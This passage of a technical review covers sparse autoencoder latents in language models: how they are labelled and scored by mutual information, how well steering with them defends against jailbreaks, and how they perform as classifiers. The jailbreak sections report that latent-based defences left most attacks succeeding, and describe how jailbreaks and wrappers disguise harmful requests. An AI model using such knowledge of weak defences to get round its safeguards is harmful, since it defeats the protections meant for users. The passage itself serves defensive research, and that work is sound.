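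These rates aren't directly comparable with the 67% for mutual information, because both the SAEs and the tests differ, but they bear on Wu and colleagues' argument about frequency bias. If many latents in an ordinary SAE respond to wording, many of TopAct's repetitive labels are correct, and a method that gives two-thirds of latents a theme will mislabel some of them. The result for the chunk-level SAE also suggests that people who want topic latents may do better to change how they train the SAE. Wu and colleagues list the unchanged training process as a limitation.

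Activation-based labels can also be too abstract. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) presents another method that labels latents from their decoder directions, and compares some of its labels with those on Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia labelled one latent "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new method labelled it "forever". The latent's strongest activations were consistently on the word "forever", so Neuronpedia's activation-based label was too abstract. This is a hand-picked case, but it shows that activation-based labels don't always favour wording over meaning.

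### Amplification and calibration

For the steering experiment, Wu and colleagues defined two edits to the residual stream vector $\mathbf{x}$. Both act on a chosen set $S$ of latents. The first, amplification, strengthens or weakens whatever is already present:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\sum_{i\in S}\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the latents and a negative one weakens them. The setting $\alpha=-1$ is meant to erase them. The second edit, calibration, removes the latents' current contributions and replaces them with a fixed amount of their average direction:

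$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \sum_{i\in S}\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i + \beta\,\bar{\mathbf{d}}, \qquad \bar{\mathbf{d}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\mathbf{d}_i$$

Amplification does nothing at a token where all the dot products are zero or negative, whereas calibration adds the same vector $\beta\bar{\mathbf{d}}$ at every token.

The SAE keeps only the 20 largest activations, but both rules use every positive dot product in the set, so they can erase a latent that the SAE would treat as inactive. Erasing several latents together also removes too much when their directions overlap. For example, if $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$ have length 1 and a dot product of 0.6, and $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{d}_1$, then erasing both subtracts $\mathbf{d}_1 + 0.6\,\mathbf{d}_2$, which leaves $-0.6\,\mathbf{d}_2$ instead of zero.

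The averaging in calibration matters even more for interpreting the results. The average of 141 perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of only 0.08. If each pair has a dot product of 0.1 instead, the average has a length of 0.33. Averaging keeps what the directions have in common and cancels most of what distinguishes them. The shared part might represent safety, or it might be something that most of the SAE's latents have in common.

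### The jailbreak test

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Wu and colleagues looked for latents that might help to defend against jailbreaks by having GPT-4o-mini compare the labels with an existing list of hazards and with their own list of seven kinds of safeguard. They considered only labels with the judge's top grade, and found 48 harm latents and 141 safety latents.

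The Erase Harmful defence removes the harm latents wherever they appear. The other defence, Aware Security, uses calibration to add the average of the safety latents, with $\beta=2.5$. Wu and colleagues measured the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded on Salad-Bench, a safety benchmark, and measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, which scores answers to ordinary questions out of ten.

| Defence | Successful attacks | MT-Bench score |
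|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 6.5 |
| Erase harm latents | 81.0% | 5.9 |
| Add safety latents | 73.2% | 6.0 |
| Both edits | 72.8% | 5.9 |
| Self-Reminder prompt | 73.0% | 6.3 |
| Self-Robustness | 16.2% | 5.3 |

Wu and colleagues tested a random 10% of the benchmark samples because some rival defences were slow. Every published attack success rate is a multiple of 0.2 percentage points, which fits a test of 500 prompts. If so, adding the safety latents stopped 42 more attacks, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in the success rate is about 3 to 14 percentage points. The effect is probably not sampling noise, but nearly three-quarters of attacks still succeeded.

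Self-Reminder, which puts an instruction to behave responsibly before the user's request, did about as well as steering. Its result fell between those of the safety latents alone and the two edits combined, one prompt away from each. Its helpfulness score was slightly higher than theirs, but the difference may mean little, because MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and if the 10% sample applied there too, the scores come from eight. Neither defence slowed the model down, so steering has little advantage in speed either. Two other safety prompts were less effective, with attack rates of 79.0% and 77.8%.

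Self-Robustness reduced attacks far more than any other defence, but it took 6.9 times as long as the undefended model on the safety prompts and 16.9 times as long on ordinary questions. It also reduced helpfulness further. Steering with latents is much faster but loses most of the protection.

Erasing the harm latents stopped only three more attacks. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model resists jailbreaks by staying aware of safety, and that forgetting harmful content doesn't help much. The experiment can't separate this explanation from simpler ones, because the two defences also differed in the number of latents (48 against 141) and in method (subtraction against the addition of a fixed vector). The labels may also have missed the latents that matter for harmful answers. The drop in helpfulness from 6.5 to 5.9 suggests a problem with the erasure, because ordinary questions should rarely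 involve harm latents. One possible reason is that the rule also edits latents that aren't firing.

### Did the labels make the difference?

The best evidence for the mutual-information labels comes from repeating Aware Security with safety latents chosen from TopAct and N2G labels instead. Attacks succeeded 81.6% of the time without a defence, 73.2% with mutual-information labels, 80.6% with N2G labels and 83.0% with TopAct labels. Changing the steering strength did not clearly improve the results for TopAct or N2G. The mutual-information labels therefore led to a more useful set of latents than either alternative, at least on this model and benchmark.

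It is less clear that they did so by identifying latents related to safety. Wu and colleagues don't report how many latents the rival sets contained, and the rival methods had fewer labelled latents to choose from. In the category "Physical Defense", N2G supplied a latent about locks. The mutual-information latent that Wu and colleagues quote from the same category is labelled "Emergency response and location tracking", and its words include "phone", "burning", "location" and "smoke". Neither latent has an obvious connection to refusing a harmful request. Wu and colleagues think the mutual-information latent works better because its label is broader, but they didn't test individual latents.

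The choice of settings may also have inflated the result. Wu and colleagues tried several values of $\beta$ and picked the one that best balanced safety and helpfulness. They don't describe a separate set of prompts for tuning. They chose layer 8 because steering worked best there. The same defence gave attack rates of 83.6% at layer 16 and 82.6% at layer 24, both slightly worse than no defence. They suggest that steering at later layers leaves the model too few layers to adjust its answer. But they kept the other settings the same, and residual stream vectors usually get longer in later layers, so $\beta=2.5$ may have been too weak there.

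Two comparisons are missing. The first is with labels made from plain logit-lens words, which lack the mutual-information score's correction for words that point to many latents at once. Only this comparison could show whether the correction helps. Without it, the advantage over TopAct and N2G may come merely from using a vocabulary and output embeddings. The second comparison is with 141 random latents, or a random vector of the same length. The rival sets show that not every safety-labelled set works, but they don't show how much a random set would achieve.

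No one appears to have published a replication, and Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey doesn't cite the work. The nearest evidence comes from a later jailbreak defence that selects latents without labels. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) ran harmful requests with and without a jailbreak prompt around them, then selected latents whose activations on the request itself changed consistently. Steering with these latents worked better than steering with ordinary activation vectors on four models. They suggest that earlier attempts to steer with SAEs did poorly partly because researchers used only a few latents and may have trusted machine-written labels too much.

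Lin and colleagues reproduced this selection on one model and added a random-vector control, which Wu and colleagues lacked. The undefended model resisted 51.1% of attempts using a type of attack that had not been used to select the latents. Steering with all 25 selected latents raised this to 88.7%, and steering with a random vector of the same length raised it to 77.5%, about 70% of the improvement from the selected latents. If random vectors had a similar effect on Mistral, they could account for all of Wu and colleagues' 8-point gain.

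The selected latents also did not detect harm. Twenty-one of the 25 fired almost exclusively at the very start of a plain harmful prompt. Steering with those 21 alone raised resistance to 91.1%, compared with 63.0% for a random vector of the same length. The other four responded to content, and steering with them left resistance at 50.4%, about the same as with no defence. A search for labels about harm or safety would have been more likely to find these four than the 21 that worked.

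## How is mutual information measured between a latent and labelled text?

The second kind of mutual information, unlike Wu and colleagues' score, is calculated by counting how often a latent fires on labelled text. Researchers use it to choose latents for a classifier or to measure how much two datasets differ.

### From counts to bits

Suppose a latent fires on 150 of the 500 texts in class A and 10 of the 500 in class B.

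| | Fired | Did not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | 150 | 350 |
| Class B | 10 | 490 |

Dividing each cell by 1,000 gives the joint probabilities, and dividing the row and column totals by 1,000 gives the separate ones. Mutual information is the sum of one term per cell, which here is 0.136 − 0.092 − 0.030 + 0.109 = 0.123 bits.

When the two classes are equally likely, there is a shorter formula, which Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, uses to compare datasets. Let $X$ be the dataset a text comes from, $Z$ whether the latent fires on it, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ the latent's firing rates on the two datasets. A random text makes the latent fire with probability $m=(p_A+p_B)/2$. For someone who knows the dataset, that probability is $p_A$ half the time and $p_B$ the other half. So

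$$I(X;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid X) = H(m) - \tfrac12 H(p_A) - \tfrac12 H(p_B)$$

where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable.

This is also the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two firing distributions. That divergence measures how different two distributions $P$ and $Q$ are by comparing each with their average, $M$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum P\log_2\frac{P}{M} + \tfrac12\sum Q\log_2\frac{Q}{M} = H(M) - \tfrac12 H(P) - \tfrac12 H(Q)$$

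For a yes-or-no variable, $M$ is the distribution in which the latent fires with probability $m$, so the two formulas are identical. The value is zero when the firing rates are equal, and one bit when the latent fires on every text in one dataset and on none in the other. Morise sums this value over all 65,536 latents of an SAE and designs steering vectors to reduce the total.

### Why selective firing scores higher

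Compare the latent in the table, which fires on 30% of A and 2% of B, with one that fires on 60% of A and 32% of B. Call them the selective latent and the common latent. Both have a gap of 28 percentage points, but their scores differ by a factor of two:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{selective:}\quad & H(0.16) - \tfrac12 H(0.30) - \tfrac12 H(0.02) \approx 0.123 \text{ bits}\\ \text{common:}\quad & H(0.46) - \tfrac12 H(0.60) - \tfrac12 H(0.32) \approx 0.058 \text{ bits}\end{aligned}$$

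When the selective latent fires, the text is from A 94% of the time, which reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.34 bits. When the common latent fires, the text is from A 65% of the time, which reduces it only to 0.93 bits. The common latent fires almost three times as often, but that isn't enough to make up for the smaller reduction each time.

For small gaps, a good approximation is

$$I \approx \frac{(p_A-p_B)^2}{8\ln 2\; m(1-m)}$$

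The term $m(1-m)$ is the variance of the firing variable. It is largest when the latent fires half the time, so a given gap adds the least mutual information at that firing rate.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, derived a version of this for latents that rarely fire. They were looking for latents that reveal hallucinations, which they define as claims in a model's answer that the documents it was given don't support. In their formula, information grows with the square of the gap between the latent's firing rates on the two classes, and shrinks as the average firing rate rises. They state it for any latent that fires rarely enough, but it is accurate only if the two rates are also close. For a rare latent that never fires on one class, the true value is about 39% higher than the formula gives.

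A latent that rarely fires scores low even if it fires on only one class. For example, a latent that fires on 1% of A and never on B scores only 0.005 bits, because it is silent on almost every text. The formula also treats firing and silence alike. A latent that fires on 98% of A and 70% of B scores the same 0.123 bits as the selective latent, because its silences, though rare, are mostly on B and so help identify the class.

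### What counts as firing?

A latent fires on individual tokens, but labels often apply to whole documents. Xiong and colleagues have one label per answer, so they max-pool each latent, taking its largest activation over the answer's tokens. A latent then counts as having fired if it fired on any token. If it fires on each token independently with probability $p$, it fires at least once in $T$ tokens with probability $1-(1-p)^T$.

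Scoring by document instead of by token can change the score greatly. Suppose a latent fires on 0.2% of tokens in A and 0.05% in B. Its score per token is 0.0003 bits. If each document has 200 tokens, the latent fires at least once in 33% of A documents and 10% of B documents, and its score per document is 0.062 bits. The score rises to 0.168 bits at 2,000 tokens but drops to 0.003 at 10,000, because the latent then fires at least once in nearly every document.

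Differences in document length can also make an unselective latent look selective. If a latent fires on 0.2% of tokens in both classes, but texts in A have 400 tokens and texts in B have 100, it scores 0.11 bits, almost as much as the selective latent. Cutting all texts to the same length would prevent this.

Activations can also be pooled by averaging them or by keeping only the last token's. Morise averages the model's activations over four tokens and encodes the average, so a latent fires on a short window. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched for neurons that respond to particular properties of text, and sometimes averaged each neuron's activation over a whole passage. They warn that this makes a neuron for French nouns look the same as one for French verbs, since every French passage contains both. Using only the last token is simpler, but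 in Xiong and colleagues' tests it gave less accurate detectors than max pooling, probably because it discards activations from earlier in the answer.

Reducing an activation to yes or no also loses its strength. Xiong and colleagues instead sort each latent's pooled activations into 50 bins and compute the score from a table with 50 columns. With unlimited data, splitting a bin never lowers the mutual information. Xiong and colleagues also found that detectors did better with the values from before the SAE's activation function, including those the SAE would have set to zero.

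Finally, the score depends on how common each class is. If a share $\pi$ of the texts belongs to A, the formula becomes

$$I = H\big(\pi p_A + (1-\pi)p_B\big) - \pi H(p_A) - (1-\pi)H(p_B)$$

The selective latent's score falls from 0.123 bits to 0.062 if A makes up 10% of the texts, and to 0.008 if A makes up 1%. Much of the fall occurs because there is less uncertainty to remove. A 1% class has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, and the latent still removes a tenth of that. Dividing scores by the entropy of the class therefore makes them easier to compare across datasets. Morise gives both datasets equal weight regardless of size, which has a similar effect.

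### The best of 65,000 latents

Mutual information is never negative, so any chance imbalance in a sample counts as information. For a two-by-two table from $N$ texts, the average upward bias is about $1/(2N\ln 2)$, or $0.72/N$ bits. With 50 bins it is 49 times as large. For 1,000 texts, the bias is a negligible 0.0007 bits with two bins, but with 50 it is 0.035 bits, which is large enough to matter. Neuroscientists face the same problem with recordings of neurons. After a correction for limited data, *Exact minimax entropy models of large-scale neuronal activity* (2024) reports significant mutual information in only 9% of about a million pairs of neurons.

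Picking the highest score makes the problem much worse. If a latent is unrelated to the class, its score times $2N\ln 2$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The best of 65,536 such latents, if independent of each other, would typically score around $13.5/N$ bits. With 100 texts this is 0.13 bits, slightly more than the selective latent really provides. With 1,000 texts it is 0.013 bits. Real latents overlap, and many fire too rarely to reach such scores by chance, so these figures are somewhat too high. Even so, anyone who ranks all of an SAE's latents on a few hundred texts should expect some of the top ones to be there by chance.

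The usual remedy is to choose latents on one part of the data and measure them on another, as Xiong and colleagues did. The score of a latent that was chosen by chance then falls back towards zero. Another remedy is to test each latent and correct for the number of tests. *VFUSE* (2026), a search for latents related to virulence in protein models, does this for 12,288 latents with a standard procedure that limits the expected share of false discoveries. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) scores a neuron by how few of the other neurons match its mutual information with a concept, and derives what that score would be by chance.

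*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compares each latent with a "knockoff", an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other latents but is generated without the labels. A latent passes only if it contributes more than its knockoff, by a wide enough margin, to a classifier that uses all the latents and knockoffs. On 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, 129 of the 512 most active latents passed, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries.

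Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but failing the test doesn't show that. The classifier penalises large weights, so it may drop a latent that largely repeats another one. The guarantee on false discoveries also assumes that the knockoffs imitate the latents well. The knockoffs are drawn from a normal distribution, whereas SAE activations are never negative and often exactly zero.

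### Sign and redundancy

Mutual information does not measure the direction of an association, so a high score can mean that the latent is inactive, rather than active, when the concept is present. Xiong and colleagues found latents of both kinds in Llama-3.1-8B. One fires on unsupported numbers and dates, and another fires on words that the source documents support, so its activity is a sign that the answer is sound. Reporting the sign of $p_A-p_B$ with the score shows the direction.

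Because latents are sparse, a latent's failure to fire is seldom informative. If a latent fires on 1% of texts outside a class and never on texts in it, and the two groups are the same size, its mutual information with the label is only 0.005 bits. Max pooling over long documents raises firing rates, which makes a failure to fire more likely to be informative.

Redundancy is harder to deal with. If two latents always fire together and each scores 0.123 bits, the pair still provides only 0.123 bits. Xiong and colleagues rank latents one at a time and keep the top 1,000, so their set may contain many near-copies. Ranking this way can also miss useful combinations. If class A consists of the texts on which exactly one of two latents fires, each latent alone may provide no information about the class, even though the two together determine it.

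*AlignSAE* (2025) measures redundancy as the difference between the scores of a concept's two highest-scoring latents, divided by the concept's entropy. In a test with six concepts, this measure averaged 0.000 for a standard SAE and 0.173 for one trained with concept labels. A value of zero could mean the two latents are equally good or both useless, so the top scores are also needed to interpret it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) instead computes mutual information between pairs of latents and groups those that tend to fire on the same samples. Someone could then take one latent from each group.

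Latents with nearly identical activations may not be interchangeable for steering. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example of two activation coordinates that always have the same value, where the model's output depends only on the second. Any score based on activations is the same for both, but editing the first doesn't change the output.

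### Other ways to rank latents

The table compares mutual information with four common alternatives, assuming that the two classes are the same size and that a latent either fires or doesn't. AUROC is the probability that a random text from A has a higher activation than a random text from B, with ties counting as half. F1 combines precision (the share of firings that are on texts from A) with recall (the share of texts from A on which the latent fires).

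| Score | Selective: 30% of A, 2% of B | Common: 60% of A, 32% of B | Reversed: 2% of A, 30% of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.123 | 0.058 | 0.123 |
| Correlation | 0.38 | 0.28 | −0.38 |
| Difference of means | 0.28 | 0.28 | −0.28 |
| AUROC | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| F1 for class A | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

For yes-or-no firing, mutual information is roughly the squared correlation divided by $2\ln 2$, so the two rank latents almost identically apart from the correlation's sign. The difference of means and AUROC can't separate the selective latent from the common one. F1 ranks the common latent higher because it rewards recall. A rule that assigned every text to A would have an F1 of 0.67, higher than any of the three latents. For this reason, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) accepts a latent only if its F1 exceeds such a rule's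 by a fixed margin.

The choice of measure may matter less in practice than the table suggests. Gurnee and colleagues compared several ways of ranking neurons for more than 100 properties of text. The single neuron chosen by mutual information had an average F1 of 0.831 on new data, against 0.832 for the difference of means and 0.573 for a random choice. Mutual information took about 110 times as long to compute, but they estimated it from continuous activations, and a two-by-two table needs far less computation. They had also already narrowed each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference of means, which makes the two methods more likely to agree. Neurons also fire more densely than latents, so the advantage of selective firing may matter more in an SAE.

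### A class name is not a description

This method labels a latent with the name of a class in a dataset. From their score, Xiong and colleagues could tell only that a latent is associated with hallucinated answers. To learn that it fires on unsupported numbers and dates, they used the ordinary labelling method, giving 24 examples of its activations to GPT-5 and asking for a summary. Using only this summary, GPT-5 then predicted the latent's activation on 24 new examples, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the real values.

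The name also depends on what the other class contains. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for a "politician" neuron. A neuron that responds to any person will score well if the comparison texts are random tokens, and one that responds to anything political will score well if they are the names of other people.

Morise reduced this problem in a safety experiment by collecting safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts, so the two datasets covered the same subjects. They could still differ in style. One of the latents that Morise's steering method selected has listed examples only from safe responses, including the phrase "you for your question". Its label based on the dataset would be "safe", though the latent may respond only to politeness.

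## How well do latents work as classifiers?

A classifier that uses a small number of latents is usually a little less accurate than an ordinary probe on the same model's activations, and it tends to generalize less well to texts unlike those it was trained on. Some results favour latents, but they depend heavily on which probe the latents were compared with. Latents have been more useful for showing what a classifier relies on, which can expose a misleading cue or a wrong label in the data.

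### Sparse probing

The standard test is sparse probing. Researchers rank the latents on training texts by a score such as mutual information or the difference of means, and keep the best $k$. They then fit a logistic regression, which gives each selected latent a weight $\beta_i$ and estimates the probability that a text belongs to class A:

$$p(\mathrm{A} \mid \text{text}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-b-\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i z_i\right)}$$

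Here $S$ is the set of selected latents. Finally, researchers measure accuracy on texts not used for selection or fitting. The usual baseline is a dense probe, the same kind of regression on the full activation vector. For the open model Gemma-2-9B, a dense probe has 3,584 weights, while a sparse probe might have 16. If a few latents do represent the class, the sparse probe should need fewer training examples and overfit less.

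In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ran this test with latents chosen by their mutual information with the class label. They trained SAEs on eight open models and classified film reviews and Amazon reviews by sentiment, news articles by topic, and short messages by emotion. For both the latents and the dense probe, they averaged activations over up to 64 tokens of each text. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four tasks.

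| Model | 1 latent | 20 latents | 100 latents | Dense probe | 20 random latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 47.8 |
| Pythia-160M | 55.6 | 73.7 | 77.8 | 79.2 | 48.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 56.4 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 83.9 | 46.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 59.7 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 45.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2 | 79.4 | 83.3 | 86.4 | 45.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 86.2 | 46.7 |
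| Gemma-2-2B | 59.2 | 80.5 | 83.9 | 86.0 | 48.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 86.4 | 47.1 |

Selecting latents by mutual information works, since 20 selected latents beat 20 random ones by about 31 percentage points on average. The dense probe still beats 20 selected latents by 6 points and 100 by 2. Scores for one latent are low partly because a single number can hardly separate four news topics or six emotions. Some tasks are also much harder than others. With 20 latents from Gemma-2-9B, accuracy was 91% on film reviews and 59% on emotions. The SAEs were small, with at most 16,384 latents for these models, and Delisle and Tan trained them on only five million tokens of Wikipedia text, so larger SAEs might do better.

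The study's main subject was a defect in SAEs. Language models produce a few extremely large activation values, and in some models these put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. SAEs use many latents to rebuild that direction, and the choice of latents changes from one training run to the next. This had little effect on classification. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training the SAE, average accuracy with 20 latents changed by less than one percentage point in every model. Classifying with the direction alone was only about 39% accurate, so it carries little information about the class, and latents that represent it are unlikely to be selected.

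### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

With thousands of clean examples, a dense probe can easily find a good direction without using latents. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether latents had an advantage in harder conditions. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Most of their results come from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They selected 16 or 128 latents by the absolute difference of means, and used only the activations at the last token, where the model has processed the whole text.

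They varied the training data in several ways:

- **Scarcity:** from 1,024 examples down to 2.
- **Imbalance:** from 5% to 95% of examples in the positive class.
- **Label noise:** up to half of the training labels flipped.
- **Shift:** eight datasets with test texts of a different kind, for example in another language.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a "quiver" of other methods improved test scores when the method for each dataset was chosen by its score on separate validation data. The other methods were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They chose methods on validation data because someone who tries many SAEs and reports whichever does best on the test data will find some wins by luck.

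With balanced data and up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, the practitioner picked SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but the average test score did not improve meaningfully. SAE probes therefore often scored best on the validation data without being better on new texts. Because noisy labels would also corrupt the validation data, Kantamneni and colleagues tested that condition by comparing one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe had no advantage on average.

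They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### How pooling changes the comparison

Classifiers can be much less accurate when they use latent activations from only the last token. With 20 latents, Delisle and Tan's classifiers were 78% accurate on average when they used activations averaged over the text, and 66% when they used the last token alone.

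Kantamneni and colleagues took each latent's largest activation over the whole text. This raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat last-token probes from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the pooled SAE probes had access to every token and the competing probes to only one. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found that pooled latents did slightly better on a biology dataset than model activations pooled by taking the maximum of each coordinate. Activations pooled this way are a weak competitor, because the separate maxima combine values from different tokens into a vector that the model never produced.

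A fairer competitor learns which tokens to use. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe with two vectors, $\mathbf{q}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, whose score for a text with activations $\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,\mathbf{x}_T$ is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\,(\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{v}), \qquad a_t=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{q})}{\sum_{s}\exp(\mathbf{x}_s\cdot\mathbf{q})}$$

The vector $\mathbf{q}$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $\mathbf{v}$ determines what the probe measures there. When either pooled or last-token versions could be chosen for both the SAE probes and the baselines, SAE probes won on 8.7% of datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the pooled probes on 60 datasets, but the three percentages match one, nine and four wins out of 46, so the exact rates depend on only a few cases. In their post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe this as a pattern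 in which promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they had found a strong baseline.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable results for latents in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They used three Gemma 2 models to detect jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. They summed each latent's activations over the text, set the sum to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and fitted a logistic regression on all the latents (between about 16,000 and 131,000 inputs) rather than a selected few. In tests of toxicity detection with varying amounts of training data, this gave F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a dense probe and 0.75 to 0.80 for a few latents chosen by the difference of means.

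Some of the information in the latents carried over to other languages and to a larger model. A toxicity classifier trained on English had an F1 score 15 to 20% lower in other languages than one trained on the target language. Across the language-transfer tests, the full set of latents had the highest individual scores, but 10 to 50 selected latents did better on average. Latents from the 2-billion-parameter model, computed from a question and its context, predicted whether the 9-billion-parameter chat model would answer correctly nearly as well as the larger model's own latents, and sometimes better. F1 was above 80% with the correct context and dropped by about 20% when Gallifant and colleagues removed or swapped it.

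These findings answer a different question from those of Kantamneni and colleagues, although the two sets look incompatible. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that Gallifant and colleagues compared their latents with dense probes on the last token, and that a pooled dense probe shrinks the advantage of latents in Kantamneni and colleagues' study. Both studies tried pooling, so pooling alone can't explain the disagreement. To find the cause, someone would have to match the model, the data, the method of selecting latents and the classifier. Turning activations into zeros and ones probably doesn't explain it, since Kantamneni and colleagues tried that and found no significant benefit. Using all the latents might, because they used at most 128 in their main tests.

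Delisle and Tan's comparison is fairer because they averaged the same tokens in the same way for the latents and the dense probe. The dense probe did better in all eight models. But they also used at most 100 latents, so a regression on every latent might still beat a pooled dense probe on Gallifant and colleagues' tasks. That classifier would be harder to interpret, though, because its decision could depend on thousands of weights.

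### SAEs trained for one classification task

Another option is to change the SAE. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, start with a language model already fine-tuned to classify sentences. They train an SAE on the model's activations for the classification dataset. Together with the SAE, they train a small classifier to reproduce the model's predictions from only some of the latents, which pushes task-relevant information into those latents. A penalty also discourages latents from firing on a large share of the sentences.

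Across seven language models and four datasets, the resulting latents had more consistent meanings than those from rival methods, as measured by the similarity of the sentences that activated each latent. Ablating them changed the model's predictions less than ablating the concepts found by HI-Concept, a method designed for causal influence, but training took up to 83% less time. Le Bail and colleagues were trying to explain an existing classifier, so their results don't show that latents classify better than a dense probe would.

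*ClasSAE* (2026) goes further by tying latents to classes during training. It reports leading results on classification and on how faithfully latents match their assigned classes, but somewhat worse reconstruction. Both methods lose part of the appeal of SAEs, which is that an SAE trained once, without labels, could be used for questions nobody had thought of at the time.

### Harmful requests and shifted data

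Many researchers expected latents to do best on data that differed from the training texts. A dense probe can pick up any pattern that happens to separate the training texts, while a probe that uses a few meaningful latents should depend on the concept itself. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

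The dataset combined harmful requests from one source with harmless requests from another, and some of each were disguised. Jailbreaks made harmful requests look innocent, while wrappers such as "How many words are in the following text" turned harmful-looking requests into innocent ones. The labels reflected what the user actually wanted, whether or not the model would have refused. The shifted test set used different source datasets, with jailbreaks and wrappers unseen in training. The training set had 4,046 examples and the shifted test set had 3,850.

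The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. No single latent could fit even the training data well. About 20 latents together classified ordinary test data almost perfectly, but did clearly worse on shifted data. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suspected that the SAE had learned too little about conversations because its training text contained no replies by the chat model. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

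The latents don't capture all of the relevant information. Smith and colleagues trained one dense probe on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstruction of them. The probe on the reconstruction scored 0.002 lower on ordinary test data and 0.048 lower on shifted data, so the SAE had apparently lost information that mattered mainly on shifted data. After fine-tuning, the gap on shifted data was still 0.039.

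Smith and colleagues suggest other possible causes. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. Or misleading cues may have latents just as clean as those for the real concept, so using few latents would not protect a classifier from them. An experiment on artificial data also makes missing latents a plausible cause. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML, a machine learning conference, 2026), three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

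Kantamneni and colleagues found the same weakness on their eight shifted datasets, and traced one case to a particular latent. The task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. The latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", didn't include this limitation. They also asked a language model to rank eight latents by relevance, and dropped the least relevant. On two of the three tasks they tried, using only the top-ranked latent raised AUROC by 0.02 and 0.05, much less than the shift had lowered it, so irrelevant latents were only a small part of the problem.

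Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, tried to fix this in training. They attribute the problem to words that often occur together, which encourage an SAE to replace a general latent with narrower ones. To break up these pairings, they replaced 30% of the tokens in the training text with "..." before running it through the language model. On the same eight datasets, the average score on shifted data rose by 1.48% for Pythia-160M and 2.4% for Gemma-2-2B, but probes on the original activations still did better. With masking, ordinary sparse probing scores on Gemma fell slightly at three of the four sparsity levels.

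### Reading the classifier and checking the data

Sparse probes do have the practical advantage that a person can trace a result to particular latents, a layer and a token. In a logistic regression on 16 latents, each latent adds $\beta_i z_i$ to the score, so a person can list the latents that contributed most and look up their labels. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes an even simpler classifier for toxic text. For each language, it selects latents that fire substantially more often on toxic examples than on clean ones and uses them directly as detectors.

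Such a reason can mislead if the latent's label is wrong. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' latents identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its machine-written label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A reader who trusted that label would have concluded that the classifier relied on something irrelevant.

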